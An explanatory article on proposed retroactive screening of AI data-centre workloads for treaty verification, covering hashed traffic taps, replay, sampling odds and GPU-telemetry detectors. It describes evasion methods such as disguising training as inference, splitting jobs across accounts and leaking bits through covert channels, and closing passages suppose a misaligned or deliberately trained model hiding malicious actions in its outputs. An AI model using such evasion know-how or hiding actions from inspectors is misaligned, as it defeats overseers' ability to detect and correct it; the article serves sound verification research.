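# Retroactive compliance screening of AI workloads

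## What AI workload records are and why they are screened again

Retroactive compliance screening is a proposed way of enforcing rules on artificial intelligence (AI). A data centre operator keeps records of the jobs that its AI chips ran, and an inspector re-examines them months or years later, using better software than existed at the time, to look for violations that earlier checks missed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) sets out the idea in a design for checking compliance with a possible AI agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper is a working draft on which Cankaya invites corrections from experts. Much of the reasoning also applies to a national regulator checking a company.

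### Workloads and the traces they leave

A workload is a job run on AI chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a computational task fixed by particular software and the hardware it runs on. Most AI workloads are either training or inference.

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, chips set these weights by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described large training runs as using hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. By early 2025, the most advanced projects were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp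 and colleagues, 2025).

Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question. The model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the calculation from input to output, and in a chatbot each one usually adds one token to the answer. Training also uses forward passes, so it shares much of its arithmetic with inference, but it follows each pass with a calculation of how the weights should change. Beneficial and harmful uses share much of their arithmetic too. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

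These jobs leave several sorts of trace.

| Record | What it holds | What a checker can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Hardware rented, hours of use | How much computing a customer bought |
| Telemetry | A chip's measurements of itself, such as power draw, memory use and temperature | Whether a job resembles training or inference, and roughly how large it was |
| Network traffic | Data passing between chips, or in and out of the data centre | What entered and left, and when |
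| Prompts and outputs | Users' requests and the model's answers | What the job was about |
| Saved model versions | The weights at chosen moments during training | Which model the chips were training, and how it developed |
| Operators' job labels | The operator's own account of each job | Where to look, once somebody has checked the label |

An operator might label the traffic between two points in time as containing the answer to one numbered request. Cankaya calls the full list of such labels a manifest and treats every entry as untrusted until the records confirm it.

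Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies already keep billing records and collect much of the telemetry, for purposes such as maintenance. A customer can hardly falsify the billing data, but could disguise a job in the telemetry by reshaping it, though this would probably slow the job down. Code and data would show most directly what a job was for, but cloud services are typically designed so that the company cannot keep or inspect them.

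### Fixing a record without revealing it

The prover is the party that runs the monitored chips and must show that it kept the rules. The verifier checks the prover's claims. Baker and colleagues took both terms from computer security, and their prover can be a company or a government. The prover has good reason to keep its records secret, since they contain trade secrets and customers' private data. The verifier may reasonably fear that the prover will rewrite the records before an inspection.

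A commitment addresses both concerns. It uses a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any length. Under SHA-256, a widely used formula, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. SHA-256 is designed to make it impractical to recover a file from its hash or to find a second file with the same hash.

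A prover can therefore store a chatbot's answer on the day the model gives it and send the verifier only the hash. Two years later, the verifier may issue a challenge, a demand for the record behind that hash. The record goes into an auditing environment, a sealed set of computers that examines confidential material and releases only an agreed verdict. Those computers hash the record again, and changing even one comma would produce a different hash. In Cankaya's design, a prover that cannot produce the record fails the challenge.

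A verifier could work out a very short record by hashing every likely word and looking for a match. The usual remedy is to add a secret random string to the record before hashing it. A commitment also doesn't show that a record is true, because a false log entry can be hashed like any other. Cankaya would therefore have devices on the data centre's cables compute the hashes from the traffic itself.

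### Limits on quantity, identity and purpose

The records a prover needs to store depend on the rule. The simplest rules limit a quantity, usually the amount of computing used to train one model. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how a verifier could check such a limit by accounting for chip time. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests the register, and the two sides see whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a violation. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified jobs cover 7 million of them, any hidden job used at most 200,000.

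Other rules allow only approved models to run. One of Cankaya's sample rules would require each AI system to be added to an approved list, perhaps after passing a standard set of tests, before anyone uses it, even inside the company that built it. Hashes suit this kind of rule well because a verifier that holds the hash of the approved weights can immediately tell whether a file contains the same weights, though it still needs evidence that the chips used that file.

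Rules on purpose forbid certain uses, regardless of the model or the size of the job. Cankaya's examples include covert influence campaigns, fraud, ransom, and helping users without approval with weapons of mass destruction. An approved model can write a fraudulent email with the same operations, on the same chips and at the same power draw as an honest one. Detecting the fraud therefore depends mainly on the prompts and outputs, and a person or a system has to judge what they mean, which is hard to do with coded rules. Cankaya considers forbidden uses of approved models the hardest violation to detect, and reasons that a system able to catch them would also catch unapproved models and secret training. He assumes that the verifier re-runs the computations as well as reading them. A verifier that only read the outputs could easily miss that a different model had written them.

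Real rules may combine these limits. In Shavit's example, a model that has had more than a set amount of a certain kind of training in writing code must score below a set limit on chosen tests. Baker and colleagues caution that, for all of these limits, proving that a prover followed a technical rule does not show whether the rule reduces the danger it was written for.

### Replay, re-screening and new samples

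A verifier can later use the commitments in different ways, which can reveal different things. One is replay, which exposes false records by running a recorded computation again to check that it gives the recorded output. Replay is harder than it sounds because chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Chatbots also pick tokens partly at random, so the prover has to save the starting value of the random number generator. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles to exact replay of inference and judge that fairly simple methods can remove each one.

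A successful replay shows that the record is true, but not that the job was allowed, since the prompts behind a fraud campaign will replay successfully too. Cankaya's design therefore screens for compliance in a separate step after the replay. Re-screening repeats that step on a stored record, with newer software or under a newer rule.

Drawing a fresh sample reaches records that nobody has examined yet. If a fraction *p* of all records is false and the verifier picks *k* at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the example of a prover that misreports one record in a thousand. Checking 3,200 records then gives a 96% chance of detection, however many records there are in total.

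The calculation assumes that the check exposes every bad record it touches. That may be fair for replay, but it is much less fair for a judgment about purpose. If the software flags only a share *d* of the real violations it examines, the chance of catching anything falls to 1 − (1 − *dp*)^*k*. With a detection rate of 10%, the same 3,200 challenges have only a 27% chance of catching anything. If the evader has found a trick that the software cannot recognise, the detection rate is zero and extra samples will not help. Software with a detection rate of 90%, applied to the same 3,200 records, would have a 94% chance. Fresh samples therefore make up for violations that were never examined, while re-screening makes up for those that earlier software examined but did not recognise.

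### Reasons to look back

The main argument for re-screening is that software improves. Cankaya grants that an evader may be able to game any single method of analysis, but if inspectors can re-examine old records with newer software, the evader has to anticipate what that software will miss. For example, a customer might split a large training run among several accounts so that each part looks small. A program that judges one account at a time would pass them all. A later program that compares timing and traffic across accounts might recognise the run, as long as the records still exist and contain that information.

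Stored records matter most against what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects to stay undetected. Both Shavit and Cankaya assume such an adversary. In Cankaya's summary, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Stored records raise the chance of detection because a deception has to stay hidden for as long as the record lasts. They do less against a state that expects a decisive advantage within a year, because exposure in the third year may come too late to do it much harm.

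Rules also change. A treaty body might approve a model, then withdraw approval a year later after a better test reveals a dangerous ability. Re-screening would then show where the model had run and for what. The prover broke no rule at the time, so the result would be more useful for repairing damage than for assigning blame. Cankaya wants the records to be detailed enough to screen against many possible criteria, and wants inspectors to be able to replace the screening software without new hardware.

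Sometimes inspectors learn what to search for only after an incident. If police recover a batch of fraudulent messages in June, inspectors can search the outputs stored since January for the same wording. Heim and colleagues count "post-incident attributions and forensics" among the benefits of record keeping by cloud companies.

The last reason is speed. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues require their recording device to handle millions of small data packets per second with as little delay as possible. Hashing is fast enough for that, but re-running the model and judging the meaning of its answers takes far longer, and Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of workloads a day even if they sample sparsely. An auditing environment can run these slower checks because no customers are waiting for the results.

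Retroactive screening depends on what the prover stored. If a data centre keeps only hourly averages of power draw, no later program can recover what happened within a given minute. Cankaya therefore favours keeping the input and output tokens because they carry the most meaning. Two slightly different workloads can produce the same tokens, so Cankaya also suggests keeping hashes of the model's intermediate calculations.

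### How the idea developed

Shavit's 2023 proposal already aimed to let inspectors establish, with high probability, whether a chip owner had run a forbidden training job in the past few months. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The owner would keep a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and check that the training described in the transcript would have produced the snapshots. The proposal covered only large training runs, not what people do with a model afterwards.

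*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness in software that classifies workloads by type. Customers may add noise to their hardware use or split a job across accounts, companies or computing clusters. The paper lists the design of classifiers that withstand this as an open problem. Today's classifiers will probably pass some jobs that they should not, which is much of the reason for screening workloads again.

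In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered keeping registers of chip activity and re-running parts of declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, but warned that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research first. Harack and colleagues were more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), and thought that checks on data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. Baker and colleagues extended the discussion from training to large-scale inference, where the stored data includes users' prompts. One of their options for protecting privacy is to keep this data only briefly, perhaps for days, which is long enough to re-run a sample of the work but leaves very little time for better software to appear.

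Checking workloads after the fact is still far from standard in these proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and finds that seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared workloads. In June 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues presented a design for hashing all the traffic in and out of a data centre, which could provide a foundation for such checks. Cankaya's own draft builds on that design and makes programmable, repeated screening an explicit purpose of the stored records.

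No system of the kind Cankaya describes is in use. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account that he reviewed, stresses at his request that the design is a proposal and that many of its pieces still need extensive work. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The passages from both governments' statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention verification. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

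## A proposed treaty system that records everything and audits samples later

Cankaya designed his system for a treaty between rivals who expect each other to cheat. He assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and that the verifier is a rival government that would gladly steal model weights and trade secrets during an inspection. He also assumes that both have the strongest hacking abilities in the world. The system has to be installable in existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. It should cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya summarises the working principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after".

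### From request to stored record

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short message inviting customers to confirm their account details. A bank might send it as a routine notice, or a fraudster might send it to collect passwords.

A gateway at the entrance to the data centre decrypts the encrypted request, which then passes a network tap, a device on the cable that copies or intercepts traffic. Cankaya and colleagues, who describe such a device in detail, would place it behind the gateway so that it handles readable data. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the tap hashes the encrypted version, and the operator stores the keys so that auditors can decrypt the traffic later.

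The tap receives a stream of bytes in which the user's words are mixed with other customers' traffic, file transfers and engineers' remote logins, and it cannot identify which bytes belong to a request. It divides the stream into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and computes a hash of each group. When the chatbot's answer leaves over the same cable, the tap hashes it in the same way.

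A component called a warden alters passing traffic to block hidden messages. Some fields in a packet's header can hold almost any value, so an operator could use them to smuggle information out. The warden overwrites these fields with random numbers. To stop either party from controlling the numbers, each party's device commits to a value before either reveals one, and the warden combines the two values. It also sends the packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a message too.

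The hashes travel to the verifier along an optical fibre. A splitter, in its simplest form two strands of glass fused together, gives the prover a copy of the same light. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The tap adds no timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry hidden information. Instead, each party records when the hashes arrive.

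The prover keeps the request and the answer, or whatever it needs to reproduce them exactly, and adds an entry to its manifest, but nobody judges the message at this point. The prover may give the verifier a coarse version of the manifest that labels one range of hashes as a chatbot answer and another as a file download, and keep a detailed version for audits.

### From challenge to verdict

Cankaya allows the verifier to issue a challenge at any later date, as long as the hashes and the data behind them still exist. For example, a random draw eighteen months later might pick the hashes that cover the message. The challenge enters the auditing environment over a one-way link, and the prover supplies the matching data, the manifest entries and the technical details for a replay. The auditing environment is inside the prover's data centre and might fill only three server racks. Confidential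 data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form.

The environment contains at least three separate sets of computers. The prover trusts one set, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. The sets come from different suppliers and run different software because a flaw common to all of them could defeat the comparison between them. Cankaya chose this arrangement because he considers it almost impossible for rival states to build a processor that both trust. He notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build jointly trusted electronics and have failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal chips.

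Each set of computers independently reassembles the request and the answer from the pieces of traffic and checks them against the hashes and the manifest. It then replays the computation with the model, software, chip type, chip arrangement and batch size (the number of requests the chips process together) that the prover declared. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference, so the prover could log it as one extra number per forward pass. Exact replay still has unsolved technical problems.

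A practical replay needs fast AI chips, which are too complex for either party to verify. A small trusted device therefore gives the chips the inputs but withholds the output the prover claimed. A tampered chip cannot copy that output, so it can match the claim only by doing the calculation correctly.

After the replay, the software screens the job by checking whether it was inference, as declared, whether the model was on the approved list, and whether the message served a forbidden use. The list check is mechanical, but the check on use requires judgement, which Cankaya would leave to inspector agents, AI systems that read the records. Judging use may also require more than one record. A single message about account details looks harmless, while 40,000 versions naming different banks look like fraud. A random sample might include only one of them, and the inspectors would then need further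 challenges to see the pattern.

Finally, the sets of computers compare their verdicts and release a verdict only if they agree. If they found no violation, the verifier by default learns only which hashes passed. If they found one, the verdict can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

A check can also break off before it reaches a verdict, in one of three ways:

- The prover cannot produce the data, or the data does not match its hash. Cankaya counts this as an outright failure by the prover.
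- The replay gives a different output from the recorded one. The prover may have declared false technical details or misdescribed the workload, but the equipment may also have malfunctioned. The mismatch calls for an investigation.
- The sets of computers disagree with each other. Nothing leaves the auditing environment, and the disagreement itself triggers an investigation.

Cankaya leaves open what an investigation would involve, since this is partly a political question, but he recognises that much depends on it. A failed replay does not show whether the prover cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the software misjudged an unusual case. An investigation would need to distinguish these causes, because evaders have less to fear if they can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, and treating every malfunction as cheating would soon wreck the agreement.

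*Calling Out Cheaters* addresses a similar problem in cryptography. In the basic model of covert cheating, the honest party may notice that somebody cheated but cannot prove it to a judge. The paper solves this with a certificate that the honest party can publish as proof. A missing record under Cankaya's design comes fairly close to such proof, because both parties hold the same hash and three independent sets of computers can report that nothing matches it. A verdict that a message was fraudulent is much easier to dispute than a missing record.

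The verifier could also use failed checks to leak information. It could make its computers produce results that differ from the others', and each deliberate mismatch would pass one bit to the outside. The auditing environment handles model weights and customers' data, so Cankaya treats even a few leaked bits as potentially serious. He wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before they become suspicious.

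### Fixed taps and replaceable software

Cankaya wants the tap to do as little as possible. Its logic would be built into the hardware, with no program to update, and it would never interpret the traffic's content. The tap sits inside the prover's building and handles all the prover's secrets, yet the verifier has to rely on it. Every extra function would give one party another place to hide a malicious instruction and the other more to inspect. The tap also has to keep up with the full flow of traffic.

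The auditing environment is under no such time pressure, so Cankaya puts all the complicated work there, in software that the parties can replace.

Separating recording from auditing makes re-screening possible. The tap hashes all the traffic, whether or not it seems relevant at the time, so the parties can load a better program written in 2029 into the auditing environment and run it on records from 2026 without changing the hashes, the cables or any device in the data centre. If the tap had instead classified each workload in 2026 and stored only the label "permitted chat", the 2029 program would have only that label to examine.

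A simple tap is less convenient for the verifier because the hashes reveal neither the content of the traffic nor its type, and they split files at arbitrary points. Without a manifest, the verifier would have to challenge long stretches of traffic to be sure of obtaining complete files. Cankaya asks readers whether the tap should be able to recognise files after all.

Later software also cannot recover data that the taps never captured. For inference, Cankaya proposes monitoring units of perhaps a few hundred chips by tapping the cables that enter and leave each unit. A calculation inside a unit appears in the record only through the traffic it causes on those cables, unless the parties add his optional checks on the chips' memory. Training requires larger units or taps on internal cables, which carry far more data.

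Cankaya mentions that a small trusted device could check whether both parties have signed a piece of code before the auditing environment uses it. For new screening software, this would protect the prover against a program written to spy on it. It would also show the prover what the software looks for, and although the prover could no longer alter its old records, it could adapt its future workloads. A prover with something to hide might also refuse to sign, so an agreement would need a procedure for approving updates over one party's objection.

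### The argument about future software

Cankaya argues that an evader would have to anticipate what later software will miss. This argument depends on the evader having to act first. Normally an evader can study a detector and try disguises until one works, and Cankaya accepts that a state could secretly rehearse its attacks on a replica of the whole verification system. But with stored records, the evader has to settle on a disguise by the day the tap hashes the traffic, and the inspectors can choose their detector years later. A rehearsal can only test the disguise against the software available at the time.

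Later screening may still fail to catch an evader. The record has to contain some trace of the violation. If a fraudster's request matches a bank's word for word, and nothing else in the traffic distinguishes them, no later program can tell them apart. The inspectors' software also has to become more robust, and Cankaya lists as an open question whether progress in AI will make classifiers more robust as well as making the monitored systems more capable. Re-screening has an advantage because the recorded disguise can't change, so software from 2029 only has to detect violations disguised with the evader's 2026 methods.

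Some small-scale evidence suggests that acting second helps. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI*, built a system in which a computer commits to a language model's answer and a checker later reruns the question several times. The checker accepts the committed answer if its typical distance in meaning from the new answers is below a threshold.

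With a fixed threshold, 27 of 29 fabricated answers passed, even though the checker ran each question five times. Extra runs did not help, because they measured the distance more precisely without changing it. The best fixed threshold that rejected no honest answers caught 9 of the 29. Alimoğlu then calculated a separate threshold for each answer after the computer had committed to it. This caught 19 of the 29, again with no honest answer rejected. It also caught 11 of 15 fabrications from an attacker built to defeat it, because the attacker had to commit to each answer before the threshold was calculated.

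These are very small numbers from an artificial set of questions, and with three runs instead of five the new method wrongly rejected 3 of 15 honest answers. The experiment also gives no evidence on whether software will get better at judging purpose. It does suggest that cheating is harder when the checker decides the details of the test after the cheat has committed itself.

### What random samples can catch

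The auditing environment can examine only a small part of the records. The table below uses the sampling formula, now written as 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*, where *p* is the share of records that contain a violation, *s* is the software's detection rate and *n* is the number of records checked.

The first four columns come from Cankaya's draft, which assumes perfect detection. The last two are illustrative calculations that assume 0.1% of records contain a violation.

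| Records checked (*n*) | Violating share that a clean result rules out above, with 95% confidence | Chance of catching 1% violations | Chance of catching 0.1% violations | 0.1% violations, *s* = 0.1 | 0.1% violations, *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.52% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.93% | 3.0% | 23.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.23% | 9.5% | 59.4% |
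| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 100% | 95.03% | 25.9% | 93.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | about 100% | 99.995% | 63.2% | 99.99% |

A verifier with weak software (*s* = 0.1) would have to check about 27,000 records to have the same 93% chance of detecting a violation that a verifier with strong software (*s* = 0.9) has with 3,000.

The software can matter even more than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that misses are independent, but an evader would probably use the same disguise many times. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the inspectors' software can recognise a particular disguise, and that if it can, it recognises every instance. Checking 3,000 records then gives a detection chance of just under 10%. The inspectors would need different software to exceed 10%, even if they checked a million records.

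A low violation rate can also mean a large number of forbidden requests. Cankaya's example is a group of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. A violation rate of 0.1% would mean 17 million forbidden requests a day, and perfect software checking 3,000 records that day would still have a 5% chance of missing all of them. Smaller violations become easier to catch if they continue. At 170,000 forbidden requests a day, the same daily check would have a 59% chance of catching at least one within a month and over 99.99% within a year.

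Random sampling would almost certainly miss a single grave violation. If one answer among the 17 billion helps somebody build a biological weapon, a random check of 3,000 records has about a one in six million chance of including it. Sampling therefore suits rules against mass misuse, such as fraud or influence campaigns. To catch rare and very dangerous requests, inspectors would have to screen far more records or receive a tip about where to look.

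Baker and colleagues describe another violation that random checks would probably miss, in which a prover might present segments of different training runs as one continuous run. The record would look wrong only at the few points where the segments meet. They recommend rules that exclude such splicing.

Sampling also works only if the prover cannot predict which records the verifier will choose. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which concerns clients who audit a company's AI service, recommends that the company hand over all its commitments before the client selects anything. Cankaya's taps meet this condition for every past record, because the verifier already holds the hashes when it chooses. But if audits continue while the service is running, the company may learn from earlier audits which records the client tends to choose. The paper suggests changing the sampling strategy often,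 or choosing every record with equal probability. Inspectors who re-screen records for years would face the same problem.

Cankaya also considers replacing the auditing environment with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. In an earlier experiment that he cites, a proof for a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds on a single chip. A hundred chips, or 0.05% of his group of 200,000, could therefore produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the share of bad records would be at most 0.028%, with 95% confidence. For a model a hundred times larger, he estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation. Cankaya describes the result as a limit on non-compliant inference, but a proof, like a replay, would not establish the purpose of a message.

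### The covert-adversary condition

Detection deters only provers that mind being caught. Aumann and Lindell (2010) called this kind of opponent "covert" in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Cryptographers had mostly designed their methods either for parties that follow the rules but try to learn extra information, or for attackers that will do anything. Methods of the first kind are efficient but give weak protection, while methods of the second kind give strong protection but are often too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell thought that many companies, governments and diplomats fall in between, because they would cheat if they could avoid the embarrassment of being caught.

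The definition includes a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a party tries to cheat, the honest parties detect it with a probability of at least ε. If ε is one half, a cheater may still have an even chance of escaping detection.

Cankaya takes from this work the condition that the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. If the chance of detection is 26%, as with weak software and 3,000 records, the penalty has to be nearly four times the gain. At 93%, it has to be only slightly larger than the gain. This matters for a treaty because great powers have limited ability to punish each other.

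Cankaya adds that a covert adversary is much easier to defend against than an open one, because it has to stay hidden every time, while an open adversary can try again after every failure. The verifier can therefore keep adding imperfect detection methods until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

Aumann and Lindell prove that their cryptographic methods achieve a detection rate of at least ε against any strategy a cheater with realistic computing power could use, but nobody has proved such a minimum for a system that judges the purpose of AI workloads. That system's detection rate depends on how a workload is disguised, and a capable evader will look for the disguise least likely to be detected. If inspectors measured a rate of 90% on ordinary cases of fraud and put it into the formula, they would probably overestimate the deterrent.

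Re-screening adds another uncertainty. Neither side knows at the time of a violation how good the later software will be, so the prover has to guess. A cautious government might refrain because of software that nobody has written yet. Another might underestimate the later software and go ahead, in which case re-screening the stored records would expose the violation but would not have deterred it.

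### Penalties that come late

Under the strictest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions, a cheater gains nothing if the honest parties detect the attempt. They remark that bank robbery is harder to deter if robbers can keep the money after being caught. Retroactive screening often lets evaders keep what they gained. If inspectors discover a secret training run three years later, the prover has already had three years' use of the model.

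An illustrative calculation shows how delay affects deterrence. Suppose that cheating brings a gain worth 100 and the penalty is worth 150. With a 26% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 39, which is too low to deter cheating. Now suppose that everyone expects new software to raise the chance to 93% after a year, and that the prover discounts penalties by 20% for each year of delay. The expected penalty is then about 112, which is enough to deter. If the inspectors wait two years to use the software and punish the violation, it falls to about 89, which is again too low.

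Cankaya acknowledges in a footnote that consequences "would need to be enforced in time". There is more time to respond to a violation whose benefits come slowly, such as a fraud campaign, than to one that brings a quick military advantage. The need to act in time favours re-screening at regular intervals, as each new version of the software becomes ready, over a single review at the end. It also suggests that an agreement should settle the penalties in advance, since negotiating them after a violation is discovered would add to the delay.

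### Objections from readers

Cankaya posted the draft on the online forum LessWrong, where one commenter thought he had greatly underestimated the burden of replay. Replay requires every part of a large software system, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips and the handling of data, to behave identically on each run, and any update can break this. The burden would fall on honest and dishonest users alike. The commenter expected many of them to respond by moving serious work to unmonitored hardware.

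Cankaya replied that inference software usually does give identical results under fixed conditions. He had tested this himself, and pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the inference code for its V4 model fully deterministic. The commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it and so, in the commenter's view, a sample can't be checked without a lot of compute. This is slightly overstated, because if the prover saves versions of the model during training, inspectors can start from one of them and re-run a short segment, as Shavit had already proposed. The software would still need to behave identically, or inspectors would need to allow for small differences. In another reply, Cankaya called the verification of training and of inference "different beasts" and suggested beginning with inference and auditing finished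 models until checks on training are ready. The commenter answered that audits of finished models are where the evidence is most ambiguous.

The design is most convincing for re-screening records of what people did with a model, and less so for records of how the model was made.

Another reader asked whether the system would forbid training runs spread over several data centres, because information leaving one site could go to computers outside the system. The reader suggested requiring the hashes of data leaving one site to match those of data arriving at another. Cankaya called this a tricky case, mainly because so much data moves between sites. He proposed treating each site as a separate unit and tapping the links between them at random moments that the prover cannot predict. He also thought very large single sites would probably make multi-site runs unnecessary.

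The commenter made a more basic objection, that the system needs a trusted way of tracking chips, because a government and its companies could otherwise build a secret data centre and do the forbidden work there. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but left it outside the scope of the draft, and thought its solutions were more political than technical. Better software cannot help, because the sampling formula gives the chance of finding a violation among the records that exist, and a secret data centre produces no records. The possibility of secret sites also makes the cost of replay more important, since an expensive system would give provers another reason to use them.

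The last objection concerned an honest prover running a misaligned AI model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could act through approved channels. Its traffic would match the hashes and its computations would replay correctly, because the records would be true. The commenter added that deterrence depends on an opponent caring what happens after it is exposed, and a misaligned model may not. They asked whether the design was meant to cover this case, and the thread contains no reply.

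The objection defeats the argument from deterrence, but stored records could still help with detection. An honest prover would want to know what its model had done, so it would have little reason to obstruct the search. Inspectors with better software might recognise harmful behaviour in old outputs that had passed earlier checks, and the prover could then withdraw the model. Cankaya's open questions include a related case, in which somebody has deliberately trained a model to hide malicious actions in its outputs. He asks whether the chance of discovery could deter the people who train such models, and which search and sampling methods would become more effective as inspectors collect more data.

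## Experiments on detecting disguised training from GPU measurements

A stored record is useful to later inspectors only if newer software can find something in it that older software missed. Researchers can test this on a small scale, without waiting years, by recording disguised workloads once and running an older and a newer detector on the same recordings. Three studies from 2026 allow such comparisons. All three use measurements of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, to determine whether a GPU was training a model or running inference, but not what the model was for.

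Some proposed agreements would restrict large training runs but allow inference. A prover that wanted to break such an agreement would try to disguise training as inference.

### How training differs from inference

Training needs more computation than inference because of the backward pass, the step that works out how the weights should change. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) put the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as inference on it. An evader can spread the energy over a longer period but can't avoid using it. However, training on one million tokens takes about as much energy as inference on three million, so an inspector who knows the energy use also has to know how much inference the prover really did.

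Power draw in large training runs also rises and falls in a regular cycle, because many GPUs calculate at the same time and then draw less power while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second, with power falling by roughly 30% during each exchange. Chatbot traffic produces no such regular cycle, because users' requests constantly join and leave the batch. Training also includes a weight update, which mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the GPU draws less current than it does while calculating.

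Inference can still resemble training. In its first phase, prefill, the GPU reads the prompt, which keeps its processors busy, much as training does. In the second phase, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and the processors are often idle until data arrives from memory. Rahman and Tajdari measured the ratio of computation to data moved in 286 deliberately difficult examples of non-training work on one type of GPU. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. Detectors therefore look for patterns over several seconds.

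### Nine counters read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that NVIDIA's GPUs already report, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the processors are. They read each counter once a second, which did not measurably slow the GPU. They recorded 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads, and 19 non-AI workloads such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In total, they collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, and no run used more than eight GPUs.

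The detector is a random forest, a large set of simple decision trees that vote on the answer. It uses 166 summary figures, such as averages and repeating patterns, calculated from 30 seconds of readings. It classified 98.2% of the recordings correctly, detecting 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the permitted recordings. Because the detector gives a probability, a regulator can raise the alarm threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more training.

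The 98.2% figure overstates how well the detector would do against a real evader, because the detector's examples usually included other runs of the same disguise. To imitate an unforeseen evasion, Rahman and Tajdari removed every run of one family of disguises, fitted the detector to everything else, and tested it on the removed family. They did this for 20 families. For the 18 that they designed without using the detector's inner workings, the average detection rate was 95.2%, but the rate for one family was only 59%.

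Leaving out a disguise is only a mild test of how well detection works on unfamiliar ones. The same researchers designed all the disguises and wrote them with the same standard programming tools, so a disguise they left out probably resembled some of those they kept. A government with its own engineers might devise a less familiar one. Rahman and Tajdari note that they did not test evaders who rewrite the low-level programs that run on the GPU.

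In each of five rounds, the researchers invented new disguises aimed at the current detector's weaknesses, then fitted a new detector with the new examples. The table gives the share of disguised training that each successive detector caught. Each row uses the same recordings throughout, so reading it from left to right simulates re-screening them with later detectors. Ranges span the results for the different disguises in a row.

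| Round and family of disguise | Detector fitted to undisguised work only | Detector from the previous round | New detector, fitted to other disguises | New detector, fitted to this disguise too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Changing how busy the GPU looks | 6–96% | – | 59–100% | 100% |
| 2. Using less memory or imitating other software | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% | 100% |
| 3. Mixing training into inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% | 100% |
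| 4. Combining disguises on one GPU | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 4. Spreading training over several GPUs | 72–100% | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5. Exploiting knowledge of the round 4 detector | – | 6–100% | 43–87% | 100% |

Round 3 most closely matches the hope behind re-screening. The existing detector caught only about half of the training that Rahman and Tajdari had mixed into inference, no better than the original detector. They then added summary figures to the software, including total energy used and how closely power and memory use rose and fell together. The detector could calculate both from the nine counters, so the recordings already contained evidence that the older software had not used.

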